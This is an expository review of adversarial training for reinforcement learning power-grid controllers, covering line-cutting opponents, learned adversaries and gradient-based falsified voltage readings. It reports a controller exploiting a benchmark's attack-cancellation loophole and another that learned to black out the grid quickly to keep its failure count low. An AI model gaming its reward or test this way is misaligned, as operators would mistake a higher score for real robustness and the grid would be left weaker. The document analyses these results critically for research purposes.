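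The study also used the same ten lines for both the attacks and the N-1 score, so it cannot show whether what the controllers learned carries over to the grid's other 49 lines.

### The same controller with and without an opponent

A better test is to train the same design with and without an opponent and keep everything else the same. Van der Sar and colleagues came close to this on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. They trained five controllers without an opponent and five with one, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. They then tested all ten on four-week episodes, both with and without the opponent. The opponent's settings came from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023).

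They also tested a greedy controller, which does not learn. When a line nears its limit, the controller simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the one that gives the lowest loading on the most heavily loaded line. The table shows the average share of an episode that each controller survived.

| Controller | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 20.9% | 1.9% |
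| PPO, trained without opponent | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| PPO, trained with opponent | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 9.0% |

In a four-week episode, controllers trained with the opponent survived about seven hours longer under attack than those trained without it, but failed more than eight days sooner when there were no attacks. No controller completed an episode with the opponent present.

This result looks much worse for adversarial training than the 2020 results, but the main reason seems to be that the controllers hardly learned anything from the attacks. Their survival time levelled off early, and training them five times as long barely helped. Van der Sar and colleagues suspect that the opponent was too harsh. They point to another team that found the grid almost impossible to operate without certain lines and therefore excluded those lines from its attacks. If the grid blacks out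 within a day or two whatever the controller does, the rewards contain little information about which actions were good. The researchers also used different training settings for the two groups, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

Automatically reconnecting lines helped the PPO controllers more than training with the opponent did. Controllers trained with the opponent survived 2.5% of each attacked episode without automatic reconnection during the test, and 5.7% with it. Limiting the controller to nine topology actions chosen by experts raised survival under attack to 6.9%, but PPO controllers with so few actions survived only about half of each episode when there were no attacks. A version that combined the best settings from all the experiments reached 8.65% under attack, still below the greedy search.

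The greedy controller completed every episode without the opponent and none with it, which shows how little clean performance can reveal about robustness. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) presents a more recent controller that borrows from AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go, and simulates sequences of future actions before choosing one. It survived an average of 98.43% of each four-week episode, which they describe as effectively solving the 14-substation benchmark. They used the grid from the first contest, which has no opponent, so the figure measures only clean performance.

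### Larger grids and several lines at once

The RL2Grid benchmark from Marchesini and colleagues includes tasks in which an opponent disconnects random lines. The best of their controllers survived an average of 29% of a month on the 36-substation grid and 28% on the 118-substation grid. On the 14-substation grid, which has no opponent, the best survived 99%.

The larger grids may be hard for reasons other than the opponent. In the 118-substation task without an opponent, the best controller kept the grid running for only 19% of the month, less than in the version with attacks. The two versions also differ in other ways, such as the presence of batteries, so the benchmark does not isolate the opponent's effect. The controllers were also fairly basic, using standard algorithms with 50 available actions and at most 48 hours of training in these topology tasks.

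*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) uses a harsher opponent on a 118-substation grid. The opponent can disconnect up to three lines at once, with at most one in each of three areas, which goes beyond the N-1 rule.

Their controller has two neural networks. The first predicts how heavily loaded the busiest line would be after each of 73,357 possible actions and keeps the 512 with the lowest predicted loads. The second chooses from that shortlist, based partly on those predictions. The researchers compared the controller with ordinary PPO and with LJN, a controller based on the winning entry from a 2023 contest. They limited LJN to topology actions.

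| Controller | Average steps survived out of 2,017 | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13.2 | 1 hour |
| PPO | 113.4 | 9 hours |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 435.4 | 1.5 days |
| LJN, topology actions only | 717.6 | 2.5 days |

Choosing from a shortlist nearly quadrupled PPO's survival time, but even the best controller lasted less than half the week on average. These averages are rough because they come from only five test episodes. Dogoulis and Cordy also did not repeat the test without the opponent, so their results rank the controllers under attack but cannot show how much of the failure the attacks caused.

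Controllers with more kinds of action do much better. In 2023, Manczak and colleagues wrote that even the best controllers failed more than 30% of the competition's test scenarios. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a controller completed 189 of 208 test scenarios, or 91%, on a 118-substation grid with an opponent. The scenarios differ, so the two failure rates are only loosely comparable. The controller combines topology actions with redispatch, storage and cuts to renewable output. It simulates the most promising candidates ten minutes ahead and has no learned decision rule.

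### Exploiting a fixed rule

Part of that success may come from a loophole. The benchmark divides the grid into regions, each with its own opponent and its own list of lines it can attack. On average, attacks in a region are 30 hours apart and last two hours. The most heavily loaded line on the list is four times as likely to be the target as the least loaded one. But if any line on the list is already out of service when an attack is due, the opponent cancels the attack without restarting its countdown, so it can cancel the rest of its scheduled attacks in the same way.

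Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore have their controller disconnect one line in each region while the grid is lightly loaded. They chose these lines in advance by simulating which ones the grid could most easily do without. While a listed line is out, the opponent in that region cannot begin a new attack. The researchers acknowledge that this works only because of the benchmark's cancellation rule.

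On a real grid, the same habit would be harmful. A storm can still hit a region where a line is already out, and the grid would have less spare capacity to withstand it. In this case, people found the loophole by studying the rules. A learning algorithm rewarded for keeping the grid running could find a similar one by trial and error, and its designers might mistake the higher score for robustness.

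Randomising the timing and length of attacks does not solve this problem, because this opponent already randomises both. Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks stop using random opponents to represent the N-1 rule. They suggest testing each possible single outage, using adversaries tailored to the controller, or both.

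## Training against an opponent that learns which lines to disconnect

An opponent trained by reinforcement learning can discover which disconnections a particular controller handles badly, whereas a fixed rule chooses its targets the same way for every controller. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained such opponents against winning controllers from the L2RPN contests, then used a learned opponent to train a more robust controller.

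### How the opponent learns

The researchers first freeze the controller's neural network, so the controller becomes part of the simulator in which the opponent trains. When the opponent disconnects a line, the controller responds and the grid moves to a new state. Training the opponent is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner. The opponent observes the state of the grid, chooses among the lines it may disconnect, and receives the controller's reward with the sign reversed.

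The controller earns a positive reward at every step while the grid is running, and more if energy losses and redispatch are low. After a blackout it earns nothing, so the opponent does best by causing one as early as possible. If the controller earns about 50 points per step, it collects about 43,200 over a full three-day episode of 864 steps. If the opponent causes a blackout after 35 steps, it collects only about 1,750.

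The opponent learns from what happens to the grid after each attack, so it needs no information about how the controller works internally. It can learn, for example, to disconnect a lightly loaded line whose loss would overload neighbouring lines. The weighted random opponent would tend not to attack such a line.

### Alternating training or a frozen opponent

With a learned opponent, researchers can aim for a controller that does as well as possible against whichever permitted opponent hurts it most. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that trains the two sides in turn:

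1. Freeze the opponent and train the controller against it.
2. Freeze the controller and train the opponent against it.
3. Repeat until the two policies settle.

They developed the method for simulated robots, such as a two-legged walker whose opponent pushes on its feet. They reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces on the robot. A walker that can withstand the opponent's pushes might also cope with a floor more slippery than the simulated one.

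The researchers trained 50 controllers for each of five tasks. On four tasks, controllers trained against an opponent earned more reward on average than ordinary ones, even when tested without an opponent. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum, was easy enough that both kinds could handle it.

Pinto and colleagues also warned that a controller can overfit to an opponent that never changes, by learning to counter that opponent's particular behavior. Learning becomes unstable if the opponent is so strong that the controller almost never succeeds.

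Pan and colleagues nevertheless trained one opponent, froze it and trained the controller against it. They argued that alternating training converges slowly and does not make controllers more robust, citing *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019). That study used a game in which one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. An opponent trained against a frozen runner won 86% of games by lying on the ground in positions that caused the runner's network to produce poor moves. The researchers then trained the runner further against this opponent, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new opponent trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had originally.

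This is weak evidence against alternating training. Gleave and colleagues improved the runner once, against one frozen opponent, which is much closer to the method Pan's team adopted. They suggested that repeating the process might protect against a wider range of opponents. Their result is at least as much evidence against training with a single frozen opponent. A better argument for using a single frozen opponent is that it takes less training, since every further round of alternation requires more training on both sides.

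### The training procedure

Pan and colleagues worked with the controller from KAIST, a South Korean university, which had won the first of the two 2020 contests. That contest had no opponent. After training an opponent against the winning controller, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a controller of the same design for 100 rounds without an opponent.
2. They put it in a simulated grid with the frozen opponent. At each step, the opponent could disconnect a line if enough time had passed since its last attack. The simulator calculated the new flows, and the controller then chose its action.
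3. They recorded the states, actions and rewards, and used PPO to update the controller's weights but not the opponent's.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 for another 100 rounds.

The researchers found training difficult when they skipped the first step and started with random weights, probably because an untrained controller struggles to run even an undisturbed grid. This may also partly explain why the controllers that van der Sar and colleagues trained with an opponent made so little progress.

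### How much damage the learned opponent did

The main tests used a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. The opponent could attack only about a sixth of the lines and had to wait 50 steps, or just over four hours, between attacks. This allowed up to 17 attacks in a three-day episode, compared with three for the weighted random opponent in the 2020 contest. The table shows the average number of steps two winning controllers survived in ten test scenarios. PARL won the second 2020 contest, which did include an opponent.

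| Opponent | KAIST controller | PARL controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 55 | 104 |
| Weighted random | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | 35 | 7 |

The two controllers came from different contest environments, so the columns are not directly comparable. Within each column, the learned opponent did the most damage, and in most runs a single attack caused a blackout. The PARL controller completed every scenario when it was not attacked, but lasted an average of 35 minutes against the learned opponent.

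Being attacked at all affected the KAIST controller's survival much more than which line the opponent cut. Random attacks reduced its survival by 683 steps, and the learned opponent reduced it by only another 20. The choice of line mattered more on a smaller grid with 14 substations, where the KAIST controller survived 343 steps under random attack and 160 under the learned opponent. In one example on that grid, the learned opponent cut a line and overloaded three others, while a random attack typically overloaded none.

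### Attacks that work on other controllers

An attacker might not have access to the controller that runs a grid. To test whether this would protect the grid, Pan and colleagues trained opponents against one controller and used them to attack others. They added the NANYANG team's controller, which had come third in the first contest, and a basic controller trained with the D3QN algorithm. They ran each attack three times and kept the lowest result, so these figures are more pessimistic than those above.

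| Opponent trained against | KAIST survived | NANYANG survived | D3QN survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 790 steps | 451 steps | 128 steps |
| KAIST | 18 steps | 98 steps | 27 steps |
| NANYANG | 118 steps | 186 steps | 27 steps |
| D3QN | 444 steps | 409 steps | 25 steps |

The opponent trained against the KAIST controller also severely impaired the other two. The researchers conclude that the opponent had learned both which lines are critical to the grid and the weaknesses of one controller. Keeping a controller's code secret would therefore not protect it, because an attacker could train an opponent against a substitute.

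The substitute has to control the grid well, however. The opponent trained against the D3QN controller did far less damage to the other controllers. The D3QN controller soon fails even when nothing attacks it, so an opponent probably learns little from it about which lines matter.

The NANYANG column also shows that reinforcement learning does not necessarily find the worst attack. The NANYANG controller survived for 186 steps against the opponent trained specifically against it, but only 98 against the one trained against the KAIST controller. If training had found the most damaging policy for the NANYANG controller, no other opponent could have made it fail sooner. A controller's survival time against a learned opponent is therefore an optimistic estimate of its worst-case survival time.

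Performance without attacks was again a poor guide to robustness. The KAIST controller did much better than the NANYANG controller when neither was attacked, but against the strongest opponent it lasted only 18 steps, while the NANYANG controller lasted 98. Pan and colleagues suggest that the NANYANG controller may be more robust because it consists of two policies and picks whichever action promises more reward.

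### What adversarial training achieved

The researchers then trained the KAIST design separately against three opponents and tested each version against all three. The table gives the average number of steps survived out of 864, with the standard error across three trained controllers. For each controller, they again kept the lowest of three test results.

| Trained against | No attacks | Random attacks | Weighted random attacks | Learned opponent |
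|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 738 ± 26 | 65 ± 13 | 44 ± 4 | 46 ± 10 |
| Random | 746 ± 59 | 102 ± 32 | 141 ± 7 | 24 ± 8 |
| Weighted random | 776 ± 9 | 91 ± 40 | 108 ± 22 | 39 ± 16 |
| Learned | 864 ± 0 | 308 ± 32 | 419 ± 7 | 333 ± 16 |

Training on random attacks gave no protection against the learned opponent. Controllers trained this way survived for 24 steps, compared with 46 for those with no adversarial training. The difference is too small and uncertain to show that this training made the controllers worse. But anyone who tested them only against the two random opponents would have seen an improvement and could have concluded that they were more robust in general.

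Training against the learned opponent helped in every test. Controllers trained this way even survived random attacks three times as long as controllers trained on random attacks, so they had learned more than how to counter one opponent. This is probably because the learned opponent concentrates on outages that the controller handles badly, so more of the training covers situations where the controller needs to improve.

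The improved controllers still kept the grid running for only about 28 of 72 hours under the learned opponent. Their average scores were negative under all three kinds of attack, on a scale where a controller that never acts scores 0 on an unattacked grid.

The learned opponent was also no longer more damaging than random attacks. The improved controllers survived for 333 steps against it and 308 against random attacks, a difference well within the uncertainty. This opponent had learned to exploit the original controller, and its training stopped before the controller changed. An opponent trained against the improved controller might find new weaknesses, as happened in the humanoid game. Pan and colleagues did not test this, and left alternating training for future work. The controller became more robust to three particular opponents, but the results don't show how it would perform against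 the most damaging possible opponent.

### Why clean performance improved

Adversarial training often makes a controller perform worse when nothing attacks it, because the controller learns to guard against events that do not happen. Van der Sar and colleagues saw this decline, but in the experiments by Pan's team, survival without attacks rose from 738 steps to the maximum of 864.

The 100 extra rounds of training cannot explain the whole gain. The procedure for the controllers trained on random attacks was the same, and their clean survival rose only to 746 and 776 steps. Three features of the set-up probably helped:

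- The controller had learned to run an undisturbed grid before the attacks began, so it did not have to learn both skills at once.
- The attacks were hard but not hopeless, since the researchers had excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.
- The "clean" scenarios also contained line outages, from maintenance and environmental hazards. Practice with attacks was therefore practice for part of the ordinary task.

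The gain is also less dramatic than it looks, because it may come from a few difficult scenarios. An average of 738 steps over ten 864-step scenarios is 1,260 steps short of the full 8,640, and two early blackouts could account for that shortfall. Ten completed episodes are also far too few to show that blackouts have become rare.

Pan and colleagues report that adversarial training also reduced energy costs, citing a rise in the average clean score from 41 to 56. But avoiding blackouts also raises the score, and the averages do not separate the two effects.

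*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reports that controllers trained with an opponent earned less reward during training, but that their results varied less across five runs. The paper presents this as a sign of more stable and robust policies. However, the attacks may have cut most episodes short, which would also reduce the variation between runs.

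### The lines left out of the tests

Pan and colleagues found that disconnecting some lines caused an immediate blackout, so they did not let the opponent attack those lines. This made training easier but removed the most dangerous single outages from both training and tests.

Some of these outages may be impossible to survive, for example because a load or generator has only one line. The controller might have survived others if it had already reduced the flow on the critical line or arranged the substations differently. The paper does not separate these cases, so its results don't show how many of the excluded outages a better controller could have withstood.

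A fairer test would let the opponent disconnect any line that the grid could do without in some configuration, and would list the remaining lines as weaknesses of the grid itself. Training against this opponent would then also reward preventive action, which matters most for outages that leave no time to respond.

### Several outages at once

Opponents that disconnect one line at a time also miss the combinations of outages that a storm or a coordinated attack could cause. Engineers can search for the worst combination directly. *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025) defines it as the set of lines, of a given size, whose loss would force operators to cut off the most demand. The search has two levels because each candidate set requires a separate calculation of how the remaining grid could run. With the full AC equations, this soon takes too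 long, so most studies limit either the size of the grid or the set of attacks. The paper instead approximates the grid's response with a neural network.

This search looks for the grid's weakest points in a given state, assuming operators respond as well as possible. A learned opponent instead looks for one controller's weakest points over time, including its mistakes, so a controller could pass one test and fail the other.

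Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, generate many operating states, search for the most damaging multiple outage in each one, and train a policy to bring the grid back within its limits after these outages. The attacks therefore vary with the state of the grid and need no predefined pattern. Once trained, the policy chooses its response in 0.21 milliseconds, which leaves ample time for corrective action but doesn't show that the response is the right one.

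*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) reports the most striking results for multiple outages. Its controller has two policies, each with its own neural network. A "general" policy acts while every line is below a loading threshold, and a "critical" policy takes over when any line exceeds it. Peter and Korkali tested the controller on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, with 25% more load than usual. Each run began with the loss of up to five lines, and an opponent then attacked at every step. The opponent followed a fixed rule and did not learn. The table shows the average number of steps survived out of 100 (about eight hours).

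| Lines lost at the start | With the controller | Without a controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

These results are hard to interpret. The controller did slightly better after losing five lines than after losing one, although five lines are a quarter of the grid's lines. An average of 95.10 means a total shortfall of 98 steps across the 20 possible single-line losses. One line whose loss causes a blackout almost at once could explain that shortfall. But a quarter of all five-line combinations include that line, so the average for five lines should be no higher than about 75.

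The paper's rule has the opponent disconnect all heavily loaded lines, or every line on the grid if none is heavily loaded. No controller could keep the grid running in the second case, so the tests presumably used a milder rule. Peter and Korkali also compared their controller only with using no controller, so the results cannot show whether two policies work better than one, or whether either beats a simple search through the available actions.

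The study includes an example of a badly chosen reward. When the researchers trained the controller mainly to avoid cascading failures, it often let one catastrophic failure black out the grid quickly. This kept the number of failures low because no more lines can fail after a blackout. The researchers then changed the main goal to keeping the grid running, which also greatly reduced cascading failures.

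### Training against several opponents

Training against a group of opponents is one way to reduce overfitting. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, explain why one opponent may not be enough, using the example of a robot learning to walk east while an opponent produces wind from the north or south. If the opponent always blows from the north in a given place, the robot learns to lean north there and stumbles when the wind stops or comes from the south. If the opponent instead picks a direction at random at every moment, the gusts cancel out on average, and the robot never learns to handle a strong, steady wind.

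If the opponent nearly always cuts a line in the north, the controller may learn to keep the northern lines lightly loaded by sending more power through the south. This protects the grid against that opponent but makes an outage in the south more dangerous. Training the two in alternation might not solve the problem. The opponent could switch to southern lines, the controller could move the power back north, and the cycle could repeat.

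Vinitsky and colleagues start with several opponents whose networks have different random weights. They draw one at random for each episode, and each opponent learns only from its own episodes. If the controller specialises too much against one opponent, another can do better by attacking differently. In tests on three simulated robots, training against a single opponent did not consistently improve robustness, and new opponents could easily exploit the resulting controller. Training against a population improved robustness on all three, but it gives each opponent less practice. With ten opponents, each takes part in only a tenth of the episodes.

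Training against a population of opponents makes successful attacks harder to find but does not rule them out. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) measured robustness by how long a new opponent had to train before it could beat the controller. Population training increased that time, and larger populations gave more protection. They tested this only in two simple environments, and a power grid offers an attacker many more options.

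Researchers can also retrain the opponent after the controller has improved, which the 2021 study did not do. Haider, Mali and colleagues did this in *ROAM* (2026) for a different problem, in which the attacker falsifies grid measurements and the defender keeps changing which sensor has which label. They trained an attacker against a frozen defender, trained the defender further against that attacker, and then retrained the attacker against the new defender. In the final test, fewer than 2.6% of attacks both hit their intended sensors and escaped detection. This is much stronger evidence than a test against the old attacker would have been, but one round of retraining cannot show that no better attack exists.

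Another option is a curriculum, in which the attacks become harder as the controller improves. On a grid, the opponent might start with rare attacks on less important lines, then attack more often or disconnect several lines at once. This could avoid the early blackouts that leave a new controller with little to learn from. Van der Sar and colleagues consider curricula promising but say they need careful design. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), a general study of learning with several agents, the attacker learns alongside the defenders, so the difficulty rises without a hand-written schedule. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys related methods, including one that trains a voltage controller together with its attacker.

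Much of the research on line outages still uses simpler opponents. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), for example, uses one that disconnects random lines from a fixed list and then waits before attacking again. The 2026 controller from Krame Kadurha and colleagues exploits its opponent's fixed rule by keeping certain lines disconnected. It completed 706 of 764 test scenarios and faced only 62 attacks across all of them. When the researchers stopped it from disconnecting those lines, it completed 679 and faced 2,378 attacks. They propose replacing the fixed rule with attackers that adapt their timing and targets, and testing whether it helps to train against several such attackers.

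## Training against falsified measurements

A controller can fail on an intact grid if its measurements are wrong. A sensor may be faulty, a communication link may deliver old data, or an intruder may alter readings on their way to the control centre. Training against an opponent that disconnects lines does not expose the controller to these errors, because its measurements remain correct. Researchers therefore train controllers against a measurement attacker, a program that alters the measurements but leaves the grid unchanged.

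*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) applied this to a distribution network, which carries power from substations to homes and businesses.

### Voltage control in distribution networks

Distribution networks usually branch like trees, so operators have few alternative routes for power. Much of their work is keeping the voltage within limits at every connection point, or "bus". Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, and the US standard allows 0.95 to 1.05. Voltage tends to fall along a line as customers draw power and to rise where solar panels feed power in, so the voltage on one street can be too high at noon and too low in the evening.

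Chung and Zhang's controller can adjust four kinds of device:

- **Tap changers** alter a transformer's voltage ratio. Each has 33 positions, and one step changes the voltage by 0.00625.
- **Capacitor banks** switch on or off. They supply reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle without doing useful work but raises the local voltage.
- **Inverters** connect solar panels to the grid and can supply or absorb reactive power with whatever capacity they have left. An inverter rated at 100 kilovolt-amperes and delivering 80 kilowatts has √(100² − 80²) = 60 kilovolt-amperes to spare.
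- **Batteries** charge or discharge.

The simulator is PowerGym (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021). An episode is one day, and the controller acts once an hour. The reward is always negative because it is minus the sum of three penalties: how far voltages go outside their limits, how much the devices operate, and how much energy the network loses.

False readings can cause a controller that is working correctly to do harm. Suppose the voltage at the end of a line is 0.97, which is acceptable, but an attacker raises the reading to 1.07. The controller lowers a tap changer by 11 steps to bring the reading down to 1.00. The screen now shows the target voltage, but the true voltage has fallen to 0.90, well below the limit.

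### The decision problem with altered observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its standard form in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step, the attacker shows the controller a false state *ŝ* in place of the grid's true state *s*, and the controller chooses its action from *ŝ*. The grid's next state and the reward depend on *s* and that action.

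An attacker who could report anything would make the measurements useless, so the definition limits *ŝ* to a set *B*(*s*) around the true state. The usual choice is a fixed bound δ on the change to each reading:

$$B(s)=\{\hat s:\ |\hat s_i-s_i|\le\delta\ \text{ for every reading } i\}$$

With δ = 0.1, the attacker can report a true voltage of 1.00 as anything from 0.90 to 1.10, and can do the same to every other voltage at once.

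Once the controller is frozen, training the attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as it was for the learned opponents that disconnect lines. Training the controller against a frozen measurement attacker is harder than training it against a frozen line-cutting opponent, because the controller can no longer reliably observe the state of the grid. Two different states can produce identical readings, and the right action may differ between them.

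Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no best policy among those that use only the current readings, because sometimes a policy can do better from one starting state only by doing worse from another. They also found cases where choosing actions at random beats every fixed rule, because the attacker can exploit a fixed rule by making one state look like another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that controllers with a memory of past readings could be more robust than those without.

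### Two ways to find a harmful alteration

Chung and Zhang assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the controller's neural network completely. The attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each reading would affect the network's output. Let *J* be a score that rises as the network moves towards the action it normally rates worst. The attacker looks for the readings within the bound that maximize *J*.

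The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It moves every reading by the full amount δ, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

$$\hat s=s+\delta\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one. The projection Π moves any reading that has gone too far back to the edge of the permitted range:

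$$s^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{B(s)}\Big(s^{(k)}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

(Chung and Zhang describe *J* as a distance from the worst action. With that definition, the plus signs in both formulas should be minus signs.)

For example, an attacker might change a network's two voltage readings, both truly 1.00, by *u* and *v* to raise the score *J* = 10*u* + 8*v* − 100*v*². The initial gradient is (10, 8), and both numbers are positive, so FGSM raises both readings by 0.1. But the score rises with *v* only until *v* = 0.04, then falls. PGD with steps of 0.02 reaches that point after two steps and leaves the second reading there, while it keeps raising the first to the 0.1 limit.

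| | First reading | Second reading | Score *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| FGSM | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| PGD | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.16 |

PGD finds the more effective alteration and changes the readings less. It also needs more computation, because it calculates a gradient at every step.

### The training procedure

Chung and Zhang used a double deep Q-network, a type of controller that estimates the total future reward of each available action and normally picks the highest. They tested it on a standard model network with 123 buses, to which they added 20 solar installations. Training lasted 9,000 episodes:

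1. For the first 1,000 episodes, the controller trains on correct readings, so that it learns the basic task before any attacks begin.
2. At each step, the controller picks an action, and the simulator calculates the reward and the next state.
3. After episode 1,000, the program replaces the next state with an altered one with probability 0.5. It uses 20 PGD steps of 0.0125 from a random starting point, and alters only the voltage readings, each by at most 0.1.
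4. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory.
5. It draws 512 stored experiences at random and adjusts the network so that its estimate for each action moves closer to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

The last step doesn't quite match the problem Zhang and colleagues defined. In their version, the controller chooses its next action from the false readings, but the value of that action depends on the true state. Chung and Zhang's formula uses the false readings for both. If the voltage is really 0.97 and the attacker reports 1.07, the network learns the value of continuing from 1.07. The estimates therefore leave out some of the harm a misled controller does to the real grid.

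### What the training achieved

The researchers trained one controller without attacks, one with FGSM attacks and one with PGD attacks. They tested each for 50 simulated days, or 1,200 hourly steps, and counted a violation for each bus outside its voltage limits at each step. They do not report how many violations the two adversarially trained controllers had when tested without attacks.

| Trained with | Tested with | Average reward per day | Total violations |
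|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | No attacks | −7.11 | 650 |
| No attacks | FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| No attacks | PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| FGSM | No attacks | −6.88 | – |
| FGSM | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 |
| FGSM | PGD | −10.35 | 257 |
| PGD | No attacks | −6.73 | – |
| PGD | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 |
| PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 |

The PGD-trained controller kept every voltage within its limits under both attacks, although its reward fell by 26% under PGD and 36% under FGSM. The FGSM-trained controller coped with FGSM, the simpler attack, but allowed 257 violations under PGD.

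Without attacks, both adversarially trained controllers earned slightly more reward than the ordinary one. Chung and Zhang found this surprising and suggest that the attacks during training led the controllers to explore a wider range of conditions.

The ordinary controller may also have been poorly trained. It allowed 650 violations with no attack at all, while the PGD-trained controller allowed none even under attack. Some of the apparent gain in robustness could therefore come from better voltage control in general. The paper does not test a controller trained with random errors of the same size, which would show whether the benefit comes from varied readings or requires carefully chosen ones. It also does not report the spread across repeated training runs.

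### Why PGD caused more violations but cost less reward

PGD attacks on the ordinary controller caused nearly twice as many violations as FGSM attacks but reduced the reward less. This can happen because PowerGym's reward penalizes the total distance of voltages outside their limits, regardless of how many buses are affected. Ten buses that are each 0.001 outside receive the same penalty as one bus that is 0.01 outside.

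The reward also penalizes operating the devices. By default, the penalty for moving a tap changer by one step is 1/33, or about 0.03. A bus with a voltage of 1.08, which is 0.03 over its limit, adds the same penalty.

If Chung and Zhang kept PowerGym's default weights, device operation and energy losses probably account for most of the reward lost under FGSM. The ordinary controller lost about 16 points of reward and had 60 violations per day. For the violations alone to explain that loss, the voltage in each one would have to be about 0.27 per unit outside its limits on average, for example at 0.68 per unit, which is implausible.

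Of the readings each attack altered, FGSM shifted 92% by the full 0.1, and PGD shifted 44% by that amount. FGSM's more extreme readings may have led the controller to move its devices further and more often. Chung and Zhang do not break down the reward, so their results cannot confirm this.

They regard PGD as the stronger attack partly because it reduced the network's own estimate of its future reward about twice as much as FGSM did. But that estimate can be wrong, and FGSM reduced the actual reward more. Both methods choose each alteration separately instead of planning a sequence over the day, so an attacker that plans ahead could do more damage than either.

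### Limits of the tests

The researchers generated all 50 test days by scaling three daily demand patterns to between 80% and 120%. Zero violations on those days is encouraging, but the days are too alike to cover a year of weather, holidays and faults.

The test attacks also closely resembled the training attacks. They came from the same family, had the same bound of 0.1 and altered only voltage readings. The controller also observes the charge of each battery and the positions of its devices, but nobody tested what happens when those observations are wrong or when a voltage error exceeds 0.1.

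This test is stronger in one respect than Pan and colleagues' test of line-cutting opponents, which reused a frozen opponent. FGSM and PGD calculate their alterations from the current network, so they adapt when the controller changes. They can still miss its weaknesses, because the gradient only describes the effect of small alterations and sometimes points in an unhelpful direction.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar recipe on controllers that play Atari video games, attacking half of the training frames. In *Pong*, where scores run from −21 to 21, the resulting controller averaged 10.1 without attacks but lost every point under a ten-step PGD attack, scoring −21. Screen images have far more inputs than a set of voltage readings, so the voltage controller may be easier to protect. Still, given the *Pong* result, researchers cannot assume the recipe works until they have tested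 it against strong attacks, including attackers trained against the finished controller.

### Whether a fixed bound describes real errors

The bound of 0.1 is large compared with ordinary measurement noise. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a study of safety checks for AI systems that operate distribution grids, assumes typical voltage errors of 0.3%, and an alteration of 0.1 is about 33 times as large. It is also as wide as the whole permitted range from 0.95 to 1.05, so it can make any acceptable voltage look unacceptable.

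Many real faults do not fit the bound. A broken sensor may report zero, and a failed link may repeat the same value for hours. Xia also tested cases where the meters are correct but the operator's model of the grid contains errors, such as a solar unit listed on the wrong one of the three electrical phases or a capacitor bank recorded as off when it is on.

A bound on each reading is also a poor description of an intruder. Someone who can rewrite a sensor's messages can usually write any number, not just one within 0.1 of the truth, but most intruders control only some of the sensors. As *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) points out, the false values then have to agree with the readings that the intruder cannot change. Chung and Zhang's attacker, by contrast, can alter every voltage reading at once, but only slightly.

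### What bad-data checks would catch

Control centres do not normally rely on raw readings. They use state estimation, which combines many readings with a model of the grid to find the voltages that fit all of them best. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, set out the standard check. If *z*ᵢ is a reading, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the value it should have in state *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error, the estimator finds the state that minimises

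$$r=\sum_i\left(\frac{z_i-h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

If the smallest possible *r* is still above a threshold, the readings are inconsistent, and at least one is probably wrong. The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution and depends on how many more readings than unknowns there are.

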